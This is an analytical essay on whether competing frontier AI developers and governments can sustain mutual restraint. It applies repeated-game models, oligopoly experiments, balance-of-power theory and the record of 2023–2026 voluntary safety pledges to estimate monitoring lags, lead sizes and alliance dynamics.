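Suppose n equal developers share a total profit of 1 each month as long as they all hold back. Each developer multiplies next month's profit by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, to get its value today. The value of holding back forever is then

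(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ)).

Now suppose one developer secretly races and takes the whole profit for k months, until its rivals find out. After that, everyone races and profits fall to zero. The value of cheating is

1 + δ + … + δ<sup>k−1</sup> = (1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − δ).

Restraint can last only if the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 1/n ≥ 1 − δ<sup>k</sup>, or

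δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Here k is the *monitoring lag*, the time it takes rivals to learn of a developer's internal progress. Restraint can last only if k is at most ln(1 − 1/n) / ln δ. The table gives this limit in months for two discount factors.

| Developers | Pairs | Longest lag, δ = 0.9 | Longest lag, δ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.6 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
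| 10 | 45 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

A company with a discount factor of 0.9 a month is very impatient, valuing a dollar of profit a year from now at 28 cents. At 0.975, the same dollar is worth 74 cents. The tolerable lag is longer when developers are more patient, but going from two developers to five shortens it by about two thirds however patient they are. This is because each developer's share of the joint profit gets smaller while the reward for cheating stays the same.

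This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the risk of disaster. Restraint could survive longer lags if cheating could also destroy the cheat's own profits, or if the cheat captured only part of the market, which seems likely when customers already use several models. But real developers would still earn something after restraint collapsed, so the punishment for cheating would be milder than in the example.

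Restraint is harder to sustain when developers are unequal. A developer with a share s of the joint profit will hold back only if s is at least 1 − δ<sup>k</sup>. With δ = 0.9, a company with half the profit will hold back if the lag is at most 6.6 months, while one with a tenth will do so only if the lag is at most one month. The smallest member of a group is therefore the most likely to break away, even if all members are equally patient and honest.

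Real detection lags can easily exceed the shorter limits in the table. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months before releasing them. Five impatient developers that relied only on public releases to detect cheating would probably detect it too late, so they would need a faster method (see the section on checking rivals).

### Two are few and four are many

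Laboratory markets also suggest that the number of firms matters. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would earn the most together by limiting output, but each is tempted to produce more. If demand is a straight line and each unit costs the same to make, a perfect cartel produces half as much as a fully competitive market. In the one-shot equilibrium, two firms produce 67 percent of the competitive amount, three produce 75 percent, four 80 percent and five 83 percent.

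Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2004), reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two to five firms, using the same design throughout. Markets with two firms showed some collusion, and those with three usually produced about the equilibrium amount. Markets with four or five firms never colluded and typically produced the equilibrium amount or more, with some coming close to full competition.

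More time seems to help two firms collude, but not four. In an earlier experiment, markets that were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods slowly became more collusive over 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and got the same result with two firms. But with four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the equilibrium amount.

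Other experiments mostly agree. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found more collusion as the number of firms fell from six to four and then to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found that two firms colluded more often than three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, cites prisoner's dilemma experiments in which three players cooperated significantly less than two, and cooperation fell further with more players.

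The participants in the Fonseca and Waichman comparisons could not communicate. AI executives can announce their intentions, explain a sudden change and complain when a rival breaks a promise, so four developers may sustain restraint better than four silent firms in a laboratory. Restraint might also prevent a disaster, which gives developers a motive that the participants lacked. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that restraint gets harder as the number of competitors grows than that it becomes impossible with four.

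### How large the gaps are

The lead among American developers can change within weeks, and who holds it depends on the measure. In September 2026, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated frontier progress and that others would struggle to catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Anthropic still led Artificial Analysis's broader index later in November.

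Amodei gave his own estimate of these gaps on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in making the delay sound like a sacrifice, but other estimates of how far Chinese models lag are similar.

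Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI, cited in ChinaTalk. Epoch compares public release dates, which probably understates the American lead, because American developers often hold back finished models while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) puts the lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain.

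How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimated that open models were more than six months behind overall, but only about three months behind in certain capabilities. ChinaTalk thinks followers are also much closer in coding agents than the overall gap suggests, which matters because these agents could help a follower build its next model.

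### Followers limit how long leaders can slow down

A leader nine months ahead of a follower that keeps advancing at its old speed can stop completely for nine months before the follower catches up. If the leader instead continues at half speed, the follower takes eighteen months to catch up, and the leader makes nine months' worth of progress in that time. In both cases, the leader gains nine months for safety work before it loses its lead. A leader that wants to stay ahead can spread a slowdown over a longer period, but it cannot gain more time than its lead.

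This limit is lower than what Amodei says would be useful. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that a lead over China could allow a year's delay at best, and perhaps only six months. The six-week delay already uses between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

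A single company has even less room to slow down. American developers may together be nine months ahead of China, but none of them can spend all nine months on safety if another American developer is only a few weeks behind. To use the national lead that way, they would have to slow down together.

The limit is higher if followers depend on the leader. ChinaTalk borrows the cycling term "drafting" for the ways a developer can progress more cheaply by staying close behind another. These include distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), copying proven techniques, and buying training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that leading American developers have about sixteen times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, enough for a thirteen-month lead, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If American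 developers paused, their lead might last about seven months if Chinese developers could keep copying what was already available, or closer to thirteen or fourteen if the Americans prevented copying.

Preventing distillation is difficult. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning still leaves its actions visible. A coding agent has to edit files and run tests on the customer's machine, and a rival can record those steps and train on them.

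Restricting computing power might shorten the American lead less than a pause would. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a thirteen-month lead and every doubling counts equally, each doubling adds a little over three months. American developers would then lose about a quarter of their lead by giving up half their computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a more optimistic estimate, that a tenfold advantage provides a lead of one to two years. Both estimates assume that the past relationship between computing power and capability will continue, which is doubtful if AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves.

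A long slowdown could also bring in new competitors. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster used for it will cost about $20.6 billion. Few companies can pay that much to reach a frontier that keeps advancing. If the frontier stopped advancing while chips and training data became cheaper, more companies could reach it, and an understanding among three developers might soon need to include five. In the earlier example, with δ = 0.9, increasing the number of developers from three to five would shorten the tolerable monitoring lag from 3.8 months to 2.1.

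Leading developers may gain from restraint even if some others refuse to join. Zagare models three states that choose whether to arm. If all three hold back, each gets 1, and if all arm, each gets 0. If two hold back while the third arms, the two get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3. The two are better off than in a full arms race, although either could raise its payoff to 2/3 by arming. In general, a group of m among n players gains from its own restraint when m is greater than n/r, where r is the total benefit of one player's restraint divided by its cost to that player. If restraint creates twice as much benefit as it costs, at least three of five developers, or six of ten, must take part for the group to gain.

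Zagare's formula gives every player's restraint equal weight. With AI, the leaders' restraint probably matters most at first, because their models are the most dangerous. But once an outsider builds models as dangerous as theirs, the danger continues whatever the leaders do. So a coalition of leaders can work well for a few months and then stop working, even if every member keeps its commitments.

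### Why a larger lead might make a pause easier

If followers limit how long a leader can pause, a larger lead should allow a longer pause. Amodei has made this argument since at least early 2025. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports an interview in which he proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spending part of that time on safeguards. If the two countries were level, he said, nothing would stop either side from pushing the technology forward. Anthropic's *2028* also calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

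Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, since its leader cuts corners when it knows that a rival is close behind. But a developer with the opportunity to slow down may prefer to get further ahead, and its government may want the same. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while stressing that the United States was already ahead of China. Someone who sees AI this way would not consider any lead large enough to justify slowing down.

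In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower that expects to lose a careful race may take more risks to catch up. Export controls that lengthen the lead can also deepen the security dilemma with China. A longer lead therefore makes restraint easier for the leader but may make it harder for the follower, and the models do not show which effect would be larger in practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he questions whether a careful company has to be in first place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that Anthropic can spread good safety practices by attracting staff and customers that its rivals also want, and that this works better from first place. He concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still influence others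 from further back. If a company in second place has most of the influence and speeds up the field less, the case for staying ahead is weaker than Anthropic's strategy assumes.

### One project instead of several

The extreme case is a single developer. If a country's frontier developers merged, voluntarily or by government action, none of them could gain an advantage over the others by abandoning restraint. The merged project could also decide how to use the country's whole lead over other countries, which none of five competing companies can do now. There would be fewer sites to protect from thieves, and companies would no longer each repeat the same expensive training runs.

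Economics might push in this direction anyway. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the high fixed cost of training and the low cost of serving each additional customer favour a market with very few winners. They propose that countries outside the United States and China, such as France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, pool their chips, data and researchers in a joint project. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They want to give these countries an alternative to depending on American or Chinese AI, rather than to end the race. If the project succeeded, it would merge several national efforts but add one more competitor at the frontier.

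That would be hard. By their figures, the other G7 countries together had about 7 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in October 2025. They answer that new methods and a narrow focus could make up for some of the difference, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

The main objection to a single project is the power it would give to whoever controlled it. Kumari reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two major risks of AI, alongside loss of control. Brivael Le Pogam, a French startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complained that Amodei's plan for a regulator doesn't explain how to control the regulator's officials. His objection would be stronger against officials who ran the only project, because customers and staff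 would have no domestic competitor to turn to. A merger would also remove rivals that can now expose each other's mistakes, and one bad safety decision would affect the country's entire frontier effort.

A national merger would not end the race abroad, either. If the United States and China each had one project, there would be the two powers Waltz preferred, and with δ = 0.9 restraint could hold with a monitoring lag of 6.6 months, compared with 1.0 month for ten equal developers. But each project would probably be more secretive than a company that has to sell its models, so the actual lag could grow. Each would also look more like a military programme to the other side. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* described even Amodei's call to slow down as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Beijing would have more reason to say that about an American project that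 combined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to respond by merging and speeding up its own developers.

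## Shifting alliances among developers, suppliers and governments

Most cooperation between rivals stops short of a merger. States form alliances, while AI developers sign supply contracts, buy shares in one another and work together on safety. *Alliance flexibility* is how easily parties can change partners when the balance between them shifts. Balance-of-power theorists expect flexibility to keep a system stable, because when one party comes close to dominating, the weaker ones can set aside their disputes and unite against it.

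### How alliances can stop a leader

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models this idea as a game. Each state has a share of the world's resources, and a coalition with more than half can take resources from everyone else. National leaders want more resources, but they put their country's survival first. Before they join an alliance, they consider what would happen afterwards, including whether their partners could turn on them.

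A coalition is winning if it has more than half the resources, and losing otherwise. An *essential player* is a state that can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining. Essential states survive in the model because some other state always needs them as partners. The others can expect stronger states to absorb them. The table shows three ways of dividing 100 units among states A, B and C.

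| Shares of A, B and C | Winning coalitions | Essential players |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | Any two states, or all three | A, B and C |
| 50, 30, 20 | A with B, A with C, or all three | A, B and C |
| 55, 25, 20 | A alone, or A with anyone | A |

Suppose A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 units. C is as useful a partner as A, although it is much weaker. If A and B plan to divide C's 25 units between them, C can first give A 10 units, which brings A to exactly 50. A could not have gained more from the plan, since B would never let it exceed 50, and C loses 10 units instead of 25.

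If A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units, B and C can't beat A because together they have exactly half. A can't win alone either, and neither B nor C should help it. If A and B attacked C and A took even one unit, A would have 51 and could then take everything from B. B and C are therefore safe as long as both see this danger.

The deadlock ends when A gains five units. A now has 55 units to B's 25 and C's 20, so it can take over the system without an ally, even if B and C combine against it.

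A small share doesn't always make a state powerless. With shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10, the smallest state is inessential, because any two of the others can win without it and none of them can win with only its help. With shares of 40, 25, 25 and 10, the two middle states together have exactly half and need the smallest to defeat the largest.

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) gives another reason to join the weaker side. If a newcomer's support would make that side the stronger one, the newcomer can bargain for a large share of the gains.

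### How alliances fail

Weaker states may see a threat and still fail to act together. In *buck-passing*, a state leaves others to resist the threat. When Hitler's army occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and Russia would hold each other back or fight to the finish. In *chain-ganging*, a state follows a reckless ally into war because its own security depends on that ally. Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914 partly because it would otherwise have been alone in the middle of Europe.

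Waltz used both examples to show the dangers of multipolarity, but his theory doesn't explain why the great powers made opposite mistakes a generation apart. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) argue that leaders were wrong both times about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Before 1914, leaders thought attackers did, so they believed an ally could collapse quickly and needed immediate support. In the 1930s, they thought defenders did, so they expected that an ally could probably hold out by itself and that whoever did the fighting would suffer heavy losses.

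For AI, the corresponding belief is about how long a lead lasts. If officials and investors think that a few months' lead could become permanent, they can't risk letting their own developer fall behind, and may support it even when it is reckless. If they think that followers always catch up, each can leave the burden of slowing down to others. Both beliefs are common, so chain-ganging and buck-passing could occur in the same field at the same time.

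Glenn Snyder describes a related dilemma within alliances. A state risks *abandonment*, in which an ally fails to provide the support it owes, and *entrapment*, in which an ally drags the state into a conflict over interests the two don't share. Guarding against one increases the risk of the other, because a firm promise reassures an ally but may embolden it, while a vague promise encourages caution but may drive the ally away. Snyder finds this dilemma more severe in multipolar systems, where allies depend heavily on each other and have other partners to choose from.

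Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he did little to reassure Germany because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain. Waltz argued from such cases that flexible alliances make strategy rigid, because a state whose partners can leave must choose policies that please them. A superpower whose allies have no other partner to turn to can change its policies more freely. Flexible alliances therefore let weaker states unite against a leader, but can also stop them from making peace with it.

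Entrapment may be less common than this suggests. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought because its commitment had emboldened an ally to act aggressively. But the United States attached conditions to its promises when it feared entrapment, which may partly explain the absence of cases.

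### Ties that cross the lines of competition

The strongest ties among AI developers are commercial. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips, although Google trains competing models. The next month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon that month. Microsoft was OpenAI's main corporate backer and Amazon was one of Anthropic's, so each startup was buying computing power from a backer of its closest rival.

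aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of these arrangements, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

A company can own part of an ally and share in its gains, which a government can't do. Shared ownership makes losing a race to that ally less damaging, which should make restraint easier, but the existing stakes are probably too small. In Roussel and colleagues' model, profit-seeking companies could sustain a pause only if second place was worth at least 61 percent of first. If Microsoft's own models lost to OpenAI's, Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would give it about 27 percent of OpenAI's gain. OpenAI has no such stake in Microsoft.

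Developers also cooperate on testing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. aicentral describes testing protocols shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and more than 40 evaluations of frontier models by the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives its members access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has not released publicly, to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic created the project for security work, but such access could also reward restraint if the members agreed to exclude a company that broke its promises.

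The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry body for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share safety research and information about threats, but the Forum can't make any of them slow down.

### The leaders work together on safety

*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal on 15 September, described closer collaboration among the three leading developers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters in Washington that the work had been under way for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Lehane compared it to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades.

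Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the companies' talks as apparently about safety rather than a broader deal to slow or halt development. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that the companies had published no joint text setting out the scope or duration of the talks, and had not said whether they would exchange test results or create a permanent body. Lehane thought the companies needed no exemption from antitrust law (see the section on domestic law).

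The three strongest developers joined together while xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers stayed outside, which is the reverse of what balance-of-power theory predicts. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports an objection from Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, that leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Gomez has a commercial reason to object because he competes with these companies, but his worry fits how the theory expects smaller parties to see a coalition of the strong.

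A coalition of leaders makes more sense if its purpose is to prevent a disaster. Majority rule is the wrong model for that purpose, because an outsider with 10 percent of the computing power could still cause one if that were enough to build a dangerous system. Restraint therefore requires the participation of every developer that can build such a system, however small its share.

This makes flexible alliances much less useful. A state that loses an ally can look for another of similar strength, but if Google left a mutual slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI could not replace it with Cohere, because Google would still be racing. Each member can also demand concessions for staying, since the others have no substitute for it.

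### Cursor changes hands

The fastest recent realignment began in June 2026, when SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Shah and Kalia describe the deal as all-stock. Cursor, made by the startup Anysphere, is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together.

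SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It also refused to supply future models, including Astra. OpenAI and Cursor had worked together for nearly four years.

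OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor after SpaceX acquired the company. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought that company, and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had a competitive motive, since it sells its own coding agent, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concludes that the withdrawal makes access to models a competitive weapon.

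OpenAI's contract gave it a limited period to cancel if somebody else took control of Cursor, much as a state might promise to defend an ally only under certain conditions. The cutoff was only a partial penalty because, IDC notes, programmers could keep using OpenAI's supported models in Cursor through their own accounts. They mainly lost the convenience of getting the models through Cursor.

The speed of the break also shows a difference between companies and states. Cursor, a customer of OpenAI, became part of a competitor when its owners sold it, whereas a state can change alliances and remain independent.

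### Do developers balance or join the leader?

Political scientists call joining the stronger side *bandwagoning*. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) notes that scholars have traditionally expected states to balance against growing power, while foreign policymakers have often expected them to bandwagon. He argues that states may join the stronger side in the hope of sharing its gains.

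The evidence from AI is mixed. SpaceX and Cursor combined to challenge stronger competitors, which looks like balancing. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic could be balancing against OpenAI, but Microsoft already owned a large part of OpenAI, so it seems more likely that it wanted to profit whichever of them won. Investors often back competing companies, and one company can supply both sides of a rivalry for years without either side considering it disloyal.

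Companies have less reason than states to fear a stronger partner, because their owners can profit from giving up independence. Cursor's owners, for example, received $60 billion in shares. A small developer whose owners are happy to sell has little reason to help others hold back a leader that might buy it.

An AI company can also lose strength when its researchers leave to start a competitor. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years it was competing for the lead. States sometimes split, but generals can't usually resign and start a rival power with outside investors. A developer that relies on a partner's strength has to consider whether the partner's best researchers will still be there next year.

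Even successful balancing may not produce restraint. Allied states can deter an attack by promising to fight together, even if none of them builds another weapon. Developers have to build better models to keep a leader from dominating the market, because a promise of future cooperation won't prevent that. Two allied developers, each with half as many chips as the leader, also can't match its largest training run unless they pool their chips and work on the same model. An alliance against a leader may therefore keep more companies competing while making all of them develop AI faster.

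A developer also finds it harder to slow down when its investors can sell, its customers can switch and governments can favour a competitor, much as Waltz would expect. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for potentially record-breaking public share offerings, although OpenAI had decided to wait until after 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A chief executive who wants to slow development must persuade shareholders who may prefer a faster competitor.

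### Who could cut off a developer that raced

Suppliers might be able to enforce restraint that developers can't enforce themselves. The method for finding essential players also applies to suppliers. Suppose a developer breaks a mutual slowdown and needs more than 50 units of new computing power to keep racing, and three suppliers have 100 units between them. If the suppliers have 40, 35 and 25 units, any two can provide enough, so no single supplier can stop the developer by refusing to sell. If they have 55, 25 and 20, the largest can stop the developer alone, because the other two have only 45 between them.

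Nvidia is the closest thing to a dominant supplier, since most developers outside Google rely heavily on its chips. If Nvidia refused to sell a developer more chips, the effect would be slow, because the developer could keep using the ones it had. A cloud company could act faster by switching off the computers it rents to a developer, if the contract allowed that. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, while Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, and xAI has built large data centres of its own. Pressure from cloud companies would be strongest against Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google could largely ignore it.

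Suppliers also have good reasons not to refuse sales to a developer that breaches restraint. A developer that races buys more computing power than one that holds back, so its suppliers earn more. If one supplier refuses and another doesn't, the first loses a customer and the race continues. Each supplier would like the others to give up the sales, which is another case of buck-passing.

A supplier that owns shares in a developer loses even more money by cutting it off. If a cutoff reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft would lose about $27 billion on its stake, as well as the revenue from OpenAI's cloud contracts. By contrast, Google would weaken a competitor if it cut off Anthropic, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was enforcing a promise or seeking an advantage. OpenAI's treatment of Cursor is already open to both interpretations.

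Suppliers would be more likely to act if a government ordered all of them to refuse at the same time. The United States has used export controls in this way to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. It has also used its position as a customer against an American developer, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Segal reads that decision as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others, although the dispute had nothing to do with the pace of development. Companies that remember it may hesitate to support letting Washington decide who gets computing power, even if they want someone to stop a rival from racing.

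### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries outside the United States and China face a choice between what Abecassis and colleagues call dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI systems, the supplier can restrict access, copy sensitive data or raise its price. If they limit their use of those systems, they may fall behind economically and militarily. Segal adds that companies themselves could cut off weaker states during a dispute over taxes or regulation.

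Even together, these countries would not outweigh the United States, at least in computing power. In October 2025, China and the other G7 countries combined had less than a third as much AI computing capacity as the United States, according to figures from Abecassis and colleagues. If decisions required a majority of computing power, neither China nor the other G7 countries would be needed to reach it. The European Union plans to have five large computing centres by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. These would help, but the United States is also adding capacity.

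Segal doubts that middle powers can achieve the independence they want if advanced AI keeps requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital. Their position is stronger in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A coalition that included the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could, in principle, withhold new hardware from any American or Chinese developer that raced.

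Taiwan and the Netherlands are both essential to the supply of chips, but fear of losing American protection limits how far they can use that power against American developers. Taiwan is unlikely to restrict chip supplies to an American company because it depends on the United States for protection against China. The Netherlands relies on American protection through NATO and would have similar reasons to hesitate.

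## Voluntary promises to slow down and how rivals responded

Suppliers, allies and middle powers would struggle to stop a developer that raced, so its rivals have to judge its intentions partly by its promises. Developers have made many safety promises since 2023, and in 2026 two of the leaders slowed parts of their work without any agreement to do so.

### Why a bare promise tells rivals little

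Suppose developer B will pace only if it believes developer A will too. A may be careful, with the stag hunt payoffs from the first section, or an opportunist, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If B doesn't believe A's promise to pace, both race and A gets 1. If B believes it, a careful A paces and gets 4, while an opportunist races alone and gets 5. Both kinds of developer gain by being believed, so both will promise to pace. If B thought before the promise that there was a 40 percent chance A was careful, it should still think so afterwards.

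James Fearon described two ways a state can make a promise credible in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). It can *sink costs* by spending money now that it won't recover whatever happens next, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can *tie its hands* by ensuring that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. Both are *costly signals*, which a party would be unwilling to send unless it meant what it said. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

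Tying hands works well in the example. A incurs a penalty of more than 2 if it promises to pace and then races. An opportunist therefore does better by keeping the promise, which gives it 3, than by breaking it, which gives it 5 minus the penalty. A careful developer keeps its promise, so it never incurs the penalty.

Signaling by sinking costs is harder. A careful developer would pay up to 3 to be believed, but an opportunist would pay up to 4, so rivals can't tell them apart by a fee that is the same for both. The signal has to be a bigger loss for an opportunist. A long pause may be, because a careful developer values the safety work it can do in the meantime, while an opportunist cares only about the lost sales.

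In Fearon's account, leaders tie their hands in front of voters, while a company has staff, customers and investors, who may want different things. Customers sometimes reward a principled stand. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* relays an Axios report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. Investors may prefer a developer to break its promise if racing is more profitable. A company that sells shares to the public also risks legal action if it misstates facts in its prospectus, a penalty that states don't face when they address their rivals. But the company can describe a pause truthfully and still end it the next day. A contract could bind it more firmly, for instance by promising customers a large payment if it broke a pause, but the pledges of 2026 carried no such penalty.

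### Promises that wait for one another

A developer can protect itself by promising to stop racing only if the others do. But if each developer waits for the others, none may ever stop. Suppose A and B each promise to develop slowly in any month if the other did so the month before. If both are racing when they make this promise, each sees the other racing, and both go on racing without breaking their word. If both had already been developing slowly, the same promises would have kept them doing so.

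If each developer copies what the other did the month before and both are racing, one has to pace first, and for more than one month. If A paces only in January and then goes back to copying B, B paces in February because A paced in January, but A races because B raced in January. They then keep alternating. Both settle into pacing only if A also paces in February. With a monitoring lag of three months instead of one, A would have to pace for six months before it could see whether B had responded. A short pause may therefore end before a rival can respond to it.

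A larger group makes the wait even longer. Suppose ten developers each promise to stop if all the others do, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being willing. The chance that all ten are willing is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. If the promise depends on only three developers, the chance is 73 percent, but the other seven can then catch up.

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The Next Web notes that Anthropic did not pause alone and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, a few days later. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by The Executive Brief, called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric and doubted that anyone would take it up.

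He was right that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, but this doesn't show that the offer was insincere. In the stag hunt, a developer does worst if it slows down while a rival races, so a careful developer would make the same conditional offer as an opportunist who expected everyone to refuse. Rivals could therefore learn little from the offer about which kind of developer Anthropic was.

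### How companies kept their earlier promises

The idea of a shared limit on speed predates the 2026 pledges. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI did not adopt such a limit on its own.

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17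 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The researchers could score only public information, so a company that got a zero on security may have taken precautions without disclosing them. Rivals also rely mostly on public information, so a company that keeps a promise without showing it gives them no more reason to hold back than if it had secretly broken the promise.

The commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 came closer to a promise to stop. Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Each company set its own limits, though. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese.

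Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

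The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark replied that the companies had helped create the race they now used as an excuse. According to Atlas Daily, he thought competition might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. One argument for voluntary policies that companies can revise is that governments can more easily require a practice once many developers have adopted it, even if none was firmly bound to it. That may be true of tests and risk reports, but the argument is less persuasive for a promise to pause, because the companies had not yet put that into practice.

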